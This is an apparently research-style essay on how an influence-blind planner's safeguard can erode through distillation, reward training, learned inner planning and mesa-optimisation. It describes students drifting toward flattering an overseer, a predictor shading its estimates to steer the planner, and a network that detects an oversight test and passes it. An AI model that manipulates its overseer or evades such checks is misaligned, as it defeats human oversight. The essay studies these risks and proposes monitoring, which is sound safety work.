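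Keeping the search may help only a little in unfamiliar situations, even though the student is least reliable there. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then made play worse. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far lower than they would have if trained on the new mazes. The search relies on the same learned values and preferences as the student, and these had not adapted to the new mazes.

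### What the student keeps

In external planning, a line of code predicts the next position, and a designer can put a cut there. In internal planning, the cut could exist only as a pattern in the text the model writes. A reader could check that the written tree gives both reports the same 60% chance of a grant, but no code forces the final choice to follow from the tree, and a student that outputs only its choice writes no tree to check.

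Suppose a designer trains a student on thousands of pairs of reports, with each pair labelled with the influence-blind planner's choice. In every pair, as with reports A and B, one report earns more right away and the other is more likely to win a grant from the overseer. The planner always picks the one that earns more right away. The student could copy these choices perfectly by learning either to pick the report that earns more right away or to pick the report the overseer will like less.

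Suppose the planner and the student both face a new pair. Report C earns 1 immediately and has a 90% chance of a grant, while report D earns 0.8 and has a 30% chance. The planner still applies its fixed 60% to both and picks C, by 1.6 to 1.4. The student that learned to avoid the overseer's favourite picks D. It never made a mistake in training, but its choice here depends entirely on the influence that the cut removed. Adding pairs like C and D to the data would expose this rule, but the designer would first have to think of the rule.

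Performance is a poor guide to whether a student has kept the planner's rule. In the Hex experiment, the first students chose a different move than the search did in 47–48% of positions. When Ruoss and colleagues compared training methods on a 9-million-parameter network, the best version picked Stockfish's top move only 63% of the time but solved 83% of the chess puzzles. Different moves are often equally good in a game, so these disagreements do little harm to performance. But in the overseer's office, two reports may get equal scores from the planner and differ only in how much they flatter her.

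Ruoss and colleagues ran into a harmless form of this problem. When their network was winning easily, many moves scored close to 100%, so it switched between winning plans and sometimes drew the game. An influence-blind student also faces ties, between a plain report and a flattering one. If it learned scores, small errors will determine which report it picks. If it learned choices, the outcome depends on how the planner broke ties and whether the student learned to do the same.

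The cut also becomes harder to change. Protecting an auditor as well as the overseer takes one more line of code in a planner. With a student, the designer also has to run the new planner on a fresh set of situations and train again, and the old habits may remain.

### Further training on real results

Developers rarely stop at training a student network to imitate the planner. A network that outputs choices is easy to improve with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to higher reward. But the rewards come from the real world, where the overseer responds to what she reads.

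Suppose the student hands in report A with probability p = 0.95. Let θ be its preference for A, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In the real world A brings 1.3 on average and B brings 1.7, so the student's expected reward is

J = 1.3p + 1.7(1 − p).

Training by *policy gradient* changes θ in the direction that raises J. The slope is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(1.3 − 1.7) = 0.95 × 0.05 × (−0.4) = −0.019.

The negative sign means that training moves the student towards B. The slope is small at first because the student rarely chooses B, but its size grows more than fivefold by the time p, the probability of choosing A, reaches one half. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, the average update takes p from 95% to 50% in about 620 steps, and to 5% in about 620 more. With the planning world's scores of 1.6 and 1.4, the slope would have been +0.0095, and training would have strengthened the preference for A.

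A planner would not drift in this way. Its code always uses the fixed 60%, whatever the overseer did last week, so the same real results could change its choice only through a leak in its learned parts. In the student, imitation and later reward adjust the same weights, and nothing marks the preference for A as something reward must not change.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a penalty of strength β on the usual measure of divergence, training settles where

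p / (1 − p) = 19 e^(−0.4/β),

since 0.95/0.05 = 19. If β is 0.5, the student still picks A about 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, it picks A 26% of the time. The penalty treats a forbidden change like any other, so a value weak enough to allow useful learning may also allow the influence to return.

Selecting students by their earnings has the same effect, because a student that picks A 60% of the time earns 1.46 on average, compared with 1.32 for one that picks it 95% of the time.

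### Whether tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such pressure is general. A *tool AI* only computes answers for people to use, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. A tool is slower and more expensive because it has to wait for a person. An agent can also become more capable by learning through trial and error which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computation. Even a developer who wants only good answers therefore has a reason to train an AI that acts.

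The fixed-planner design already acts without waiting for anyone, so part of this argument doesn't apply to it. Branwen's other reason still applies, because the planner's search code is a set of decisions about computation, and a network trained on results may make those decisions better.

One reply comes from Eric Drexler, who argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of services, each with a bounded task, could provide what people want from advanced AI, including automated AI research, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues similarly hold that readable code can supply the agency a task needs. Both replies show that an alternative to trained agents is possible, but Branwen's argument is about which approach survives competition, and that depends more on relative costs.

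The evidence is mixed on whether dropping the search is worthwhile, so competition does not push every developer towards distillation. Chess engines compete purely on strength, and the leading ones still combined networks with search when Ruoss and colleagues wrote. But Jones's trade-off and Hamrick and colleagues' results favour dropping the search when a system makes many decisions and a small loss of quality is acceptable.

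Ordinary training on results pushes a student against the cut, because the influence-blind choice earns 0.4 less per report than the alternative, whether a planner or a student makes it. To gain that 0.4 with a planner, a firm has to delete the cut, and an auditor can see the deletion. A student will learn the higher-earning choice from training without anyone deciding to remove a safeguard.

### Planning by self-prediction

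Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took the replacement of planning to its theoretical limit. They started from AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody could actually run. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and searches through all its possible future actions. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, searches only over its next action. For everything after that, it predicts what it will itself do. With h for the history so far, ξ for its mixture of environment models and ζ for its mixture of models of its own behaviour, it takes the action

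a* = argmax_a Q(h, a; ξ, ζ),

where Q is the total reward it expects if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. As with the self-predicting planner described earlier, the self-model gradually absorbs the agent's improved choices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan in much the same way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

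Catt and colleagues gave a proof that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but later work found a gap in it. The problem appears in the factory example, where an agent that starts out believing there is only a 10% chance it would run a factory never builds one, and so never learns that it would have run it. Meulemans and colleagues constructed environments where a pessimistic self-model permanently traps such an agent, no matter what fixed number of steps it plans ahead.

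*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also describes the original assumptions as unjustified. To fix this, it changes the agent to act at random with a small probability τ. In the factory example, the agent occasionally builds by accident, then runs the factory the next day because running it is profitable. After enough such accidents, its estimate of the chance rises above 20%, and it starts to build on purpose. The modified agent provably comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run.

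The repair that makes Self-AIXI work would break LCDT, which needs the probability of running the factory to stay the same whatever the agent does today. Replacing ζ with a fixed distribution would restore the cut, but the agent would lose everything it gains from predicting itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also notes that one way of defining Q would make the agent a causal decision theorist for its single step, so it would not treat its own action as evidence about other things. That would help with copies of the agent, but the agent's action would still affect its later choices.

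### The world model inside a capable student

Dropping the planner might seem to leave a network that only reacts, with no model of the world that anyone need worry about. *General agents contain world models* proves otherwise for students that are general enough. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one situation and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can give it goals and watch its actions can then estimate the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

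√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible ways to succeed and see which it pursues. For example, one could ask it to hand in report B a hundred times and aim to win either at most k grants or more than k. If it switches from aiming for more than k to aiming for at most k when k is about 90, it is acting as if B has a 90% chance of a grant. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.045 for report B and 0.068 for report A, which is small enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.3.

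In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, a simpler version of the method recovered the probabilities with a small average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

A faithful copy of an influence-blind planner would not meet the theorem's condition, because it is designed to fail at goals that depend on influencing the overseer. But the theorem also holds for an agent that acts competently according to its own model, and the method then recovers that model instead of the true one. This suggests a test for distilled students. If the recovered chance of a grant is about 0.6 after either report, the student still behaves as though the cut were in place. If it is 0.3 after one report and 0.9 after the other, the student has learned to use the overseer's reactions.

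The test would need a student that accepts many different goals. The proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an office with an overseer is not such an environment. Even then, the test would show only how the student behaves on the goals the tester tries. A student could know the overseer's true reactions without acting on them in those cases. The theorem also doesn't show that the student uses its model to plan. Finding evidence of planning inside a network requires examining its internal workings.

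### Keeping the planner involved

The safest option is to keep the planner at run time and accept the extra computation. A thousandfold increase may be trivial for rare and important decisions, but it may make a recommender that serves millions of articles an hour impractical.

A less demanding arrangement is to distil only the proposals, so that the student suggests a few candidates and the planner scores them with the cut in place. Anthony and colleagues' guided search shows that a student can contribute a lot in this role. The student's habits can still affect the final choice through the candidates it suggests, so the list needs some options from elsewhere. Schultz and colleagues' external search already gives every legal move a share of the prior to encourage exploration.

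If the student has to act alone, the designer can train it on the planner's choices alone and never on real rewards. Anthony and colleagues' method of labelling positions the student reaches is useful here, because the student's small mistakes lead it into situations the planner would have avoided, and the planner can supply influence-blind choices for those too. Training the student this way avoids the slope of −0.019, provided nobody later picks between students by their earnings. It also means the student improves only when the planner does.

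The planner can also check the student's choices after deployment. Suppose a search takes 100 times as much compute as running the student. Checking a random 1% of decisions then doubles the total compute, while searching every time would increase it a hundredfold. If the student departs from the planner's rule once in 1,000 decisions, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. By then the student has made 300,000 decisions, about 300 of them wrong. Random checks therefore can't prevent the harm a drifting student does before they detect it.

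Ruoss and colleagues used a more selective check. When their network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, they consulted Stockfish, and if it agreed, they played whichever of those moves it rated highest. An influence-blind student could likewise call the planner whenever its best options nearly tie, which would catch many choices between a plain report and a flattering one. But if further training has led the student to score flattering reports clearly higher, it will submit them without calling the planner. The selective check therefore needs random checks alongside it.

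These checks are only as reliable as the planner that performs them. If the planner's value function has learned the overseer's real reactions, the planner will score report B at 1.7 and approve when the student outputs B.

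## Planning that arises inside the network

A planner that checks a student still gets its numbers from a network that nobody designed to make choices. If that network had goals of its own, it could determine what the planner does through those numbers, without breaking any rule in the planner's code.

In the two-report example, the cut gives report A a score of 1.6 and report B 1.4. A's score includes the network's prediction that A will earn 1 immediately. If the network predicts 0.75 instead, A scores 1.35 and the planner hands in B, even though the cut still works as intended.

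People often call three different abilities planning, and separating them helps in judging whether training could produce a network that shades its answers for this purpose. *Computing a plan* means working out steps that lead to a result, as when a network finds the moves that solve a chess puzzle. *Simulating a planner* means reproducing someone's planning to predict what she will do. If the caretaker arranges her rounds to finish by six, a network that predicts where she will be at five may have to work out the same rounds. *Output selection* means giving one answer instead of another because of what it will cause. Predicting 0.75 for report A so that the planner hands in B would be output selection.

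Planning inside the network defeats the design only if the network chooses its outputs to advance a plan. A network that computes plans or simulates planners can still output its best estimate, and it may need both abilities to predict people well.

### Look-ahead in networks trained to act

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from networks that choose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with tree search. They examined the policy network without the search. This network receives one position and outputs a probability for every legal move.

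Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each one, they made a slightly altered position, perhaps with one piece added, that changed the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker one. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they ran the network on the original position, replaced one square's numbers with those from the altered position, and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell.

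In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. Patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a *probe*, a simple readout of a network's internal numbers, which identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

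These figures describe selected puzzles, not ordinary play. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so the network may not play the move it finds.

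A network of AlphaZero's type learns from the choices of a tree search, so Leela's network may have absorbed some of the search, as a student network would in distillation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, with no search to learn from and no separate world model.

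Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes appeared to grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

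To test whether these routes affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way to the same solution. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. The agent then took the long way itself in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer changed, and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in only 4–34%.

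The routes also improved when the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, which gave it more time to compute. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time as the readable routes appeared. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

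### Planned words in language models

Both of those networks were trained to choose moves, so they show that a network can contain planning, but not that training on predictions tends to produce it. Language models are closer to a planner's world model because they are trained mostly to predict the next word, or *token*, in existing text.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words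 in only about half of the poems they studied.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this kind of evidence to define planning. Under their definition, a network plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and earlier text that prepares for it. They point out that being able to read a future word from a network's internal numbers does not prove planning, because the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are also easy to read in advance.

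One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Only the largest model did so reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. When writing couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they seldom prepared the line for its rhyme far in advance.

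Other work also finds more signs of planning in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how accurately probes predicted the rhyme from the line break and from the first word after it. In the Gemma-3 family, probes at the line break were more accurate by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest model. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, probe results like these are not yet proof of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other models that are similar to Haiku's. It also treats rationalisation as evidence of implicit planning, because when a prompt hints at a wrong answer, a model may write reasoning that leads to that answer, which must therefore already have influenced the reasoning.

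Training a network to predict the next token does not always teach it to plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a minimal, straightforward planning task that two types of network failed to learn this way. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, report that such training works poorly for long-range planning, and propose that models also predict a summary of what comes later.

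Developers also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and the main Qwen-3 models to follow instructions, so these models are not pure predictors either. But a pure predictor could plan rhymes too, because poets often choose a line's words to lead up to its rhyme, and a network may have to do the same to predict couplets well. The experiments therefore show that language models compute plans, and perhaps that they simulate poets. They do not show output selection, which would require the model to choose words for their effects even where a human writer would choose others.

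### What a prediction loss rewards

A network could give up accuracy on one prediction to do better on later ones, either by using some of its present computation to prepare for later words or by giving an answer that changes what it later has to predict.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured the preparation, which they call *pre-caching*. Let ℓ_j be the loss at word j, and θ_i the network's parameters as it uses them at word i. Ordinary training follows the slope

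Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i.

The terms with j later than i reward computation at one word for helping with a later word. Wu and colleagues trained some networks without these terms and compared the results.

In an artificial task, the network often had to sum a function over the ten previous numbers. Ordinary networks learned to compute the function in advance and made small errors. Networks trained without the later terms did at most slightly better than always answering zero.

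Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. For GPT-2, a small language model trained from scratch, removing the later terms raised the average loss from 3.28 to 3.40. Another network, which could use the ordinary model's earlier computation but only had to predict the present word, reached 3.26, so the ordinary model gave up only about 0.02 per word to prepare for later ones. Most of what helped with later words was already useful for the present one. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

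A prediction loss can therefore reward the network for sacrificing present accuracy, but this only affects computation inside the network. The network gains nothing by changing the text, because the next word comes from a document somebody has already written.

The same holds for a world model trained on fixed records. Suppose the correct prediction for report A is 1, but predicting 0.75 would lead to events that are easier to predict and cut the squared error on a later question from 0.25 to zero. In fixed records, the later question is the same whatever the network answers, so the false prediction adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the squared error on report A without reducing the later error. If the answer did change later events, and training gave the network credit for this, the false prediction would reduce the total error by 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. An outer loop that selects networks by their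 accuracy in use can reward this reduction, but a loss on single predictions from fixed records cannot. If the records contain no cases of report A, the false prediction adds nothing to the loss, but nothing in training favours it either.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, calls this property *consequence-blindness*. Human text does not depend on what the model outputs, so training teaches the model to predict actions without considering how its own actions affect others or itself. The post argues that this makes the model miscalibrated but probably easier to align. In the words of a summary on the post's forum page, training is neither "cognitively-myopic", because the model thinks about the future, nor "value myopic", because the loss covers the whole sequence.

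Simulation can easily look like output selection. *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, another forum post, describes a model that was less likely to say "A" when that word would probably commit it to an obscene phrase later. The author thought the best explanation was that the model gave up accuracy on one word to do better on later ones. A commenter expected the same behaviour from a model prompted to write as an inoffensive assistant. Such an assistant would avoid "A", so a model that accurately simulates one will avoid it too.

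### The case for an inner optimiser

A loss that does not reward output selection could still produce a network that does it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper led by Hubinger before his work on LCDT, supplies the standard terms. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters for ones that lower the loss. The network it produces usually isn't an optimiser. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors but doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it runs its own search for whatever best meets some objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training, so the network may be unsafe even if the training procedure is safe.

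Training might favour such a network because a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of good answers and can handle cases that the list leaves out. The Sokoban agent supports this part of the argument, since nobody built a search into it.

Search can help a predictor too. To predict a strong chess player, for example, a network may have to look for strong moves. But that search uses the player's objective, and its result goes into a forecast. Output selection would require the network to search over its own possible answers and rank them by what they would cause, and this extra work would not lower the loss on fixed records.

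The loss does not necessarily rule out planning inside the network, however. Suppose a network has an objective that depends on what happens after training, and represents that inaccurate answers would lead training to change it. Accurate answers then serve its objective until training ends. The network gets the same training score as an honest predictor, just as two students could copy the planner perfectly while following different rules. This argument shows that such a network is possible, but not that training is likely to find it.

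### A predictor designed to have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a suitable design would make this unlikely. Its proposed *Scientist AI* has a world model that generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference network that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it does have one if its training counts errors on one class double. A language model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed, though it usually becomes so when developers add instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

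Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also hold that agency requires preferences as well as a predictive model. In their mathematics, however, a preference is itself a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. It counts as a preference because the agent uses it to choose actions. Since a preference and a prediction can take the same form, a search for goals in a network has to trace how the network uses a number.

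The Scientist AI proposal counters hidden goals with a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so adding a goal that takes ten bits to describe makes a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely under the prior. Pursuing the goal would also use computation that could have improved the predictions.

This argument is weaker than the number makes it seem. There are 1,024 ten-bit additions to a theory, and if most of them encoded some hidden goal, their combined probability would cancel the penalty. The argument's strength depends on the share of possible additions that are dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues' 2026 bound depends on a similar share. A network that predicts the caretaker may already contain most of the machinery for planning, so giving that machinery a different objective might take few extra bits. An ordinary network trained by gradient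 descent also need not follow the proposed prior. The proposal calls for more research on this threat.

Its other safeguards aim to leave the network no room to choose. Training uses a fixed dataset and an objective that does not depend on events in the world. The network keeps no memory between questions, and each question should have only one correct probability. Two of these safeguards fit poorly with a fixed planner.

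One is the lack of memory. *Superintelligent Agents* explains that a developer could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. A fixed planner does much the same each time it acts on the predictions and then queries the network about the new situation. The complete system is therefore an agent even if the network is not. A network with a hidden goal could use the description of the situation to recover information it would otherwise have to remember.

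The requirement of one correct answer causes a more specific difficulty. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x).

If x never happens, both parts are zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden goal could then determine the answer without reducing accuracy. The proposal therefore recommends refusing questions about impossible situations, and about very unlikely ones if harm could follow. But a cut often requires such questions. If the caretaker has always responded to gas reports, the planner has to ask what would happen if she ignored one. The two-report example avoids this problem because the overseer sometimes grants and sometimes refuses after either report. A designer could limit cuts to cases where the records contain every combination the planner will ask about, but would lose the cuts' protection in other cases.

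### Training the predictor on the planner's success

The situation changes if developers also train the network on how well the planner performs. They might do this because a world model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for planning.

Suppose training can change only m, the predicted immediate earnings of report A. The true value is 1. To make the effect of small changes visible, let the planner choose partly at random, so that it hands in A with probability

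p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(m − 0.8))).

An accurate prediction gives p = 0.88. Training now maximises the planner's real earnings, which still average 1.3 for A and 1.7 for B, minus a penalty for inaccuracy with weight w:

1.3p + 1.7(1 − p) − w(m − 1)².

At m = 1, a small change in the prediction has almost no effect on the penalty but a larger effect on earnings, whose slope is −4p(1 − p) = −0.42. Training therefore lowers m until the two effects balance.

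| Training | Predicted earnings of A | Chance of handing in A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.00 | 88% |
| Accuracy with weight 10, plus earnings | 0.97 | 85% |
| Accuracy with weight 1, plus earnings | 0.67 | 21% |

A heavy weight on accuracy keeps the distortion small, but with any finite weight, the best prediction differs from the accurate one. With weight 1, the planner mostly submits the report the overseer favours, even though its code still gives both reports the same 60% chance of a grant.

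In this example, training selects the outputs, and the network may only have learned a habit of underrating reports like A. But when situations vary, a network that predicts how the planner will respond to each number can get more reward than one with a fixed habit, so this kind of training also rewards output selection by the network. The Sokoban agent chose its moves directly, so it does not show how readily a predictor would learn to steer a planner.

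Training a network alongside a planner does not always have this effect. MuZero's loss, for example, has no term that rewards a prediction for changing the move. *Superintelligent Agents* makes a similar distinction between its predictor, whose training changes only the network's parameters, and a reinforcement learner, which can raise its reward by changing the world. To keep the network a predictor in this sense, a designer has to leave the planner's reward out of the network's loss and accept a less useful world model.

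To test for output selection, a designer can change what an answer will be used for without changing the question. The network could estimate report A's immediate earnings twice, once when told that the planner will use the number and once when told that a program will delete it. A's earnings are the same either way, so an answer of 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second would be a warning sign. The test works only if the network takes such information as input, and a network that can detect the test could pass it by giving the accurate answer both times. A network that always underrates A would also pass, because its answer would be too low in both cases. To catch that error, the designer has to hand in some reports at random and compare their predicted earnings with their actual earnings.
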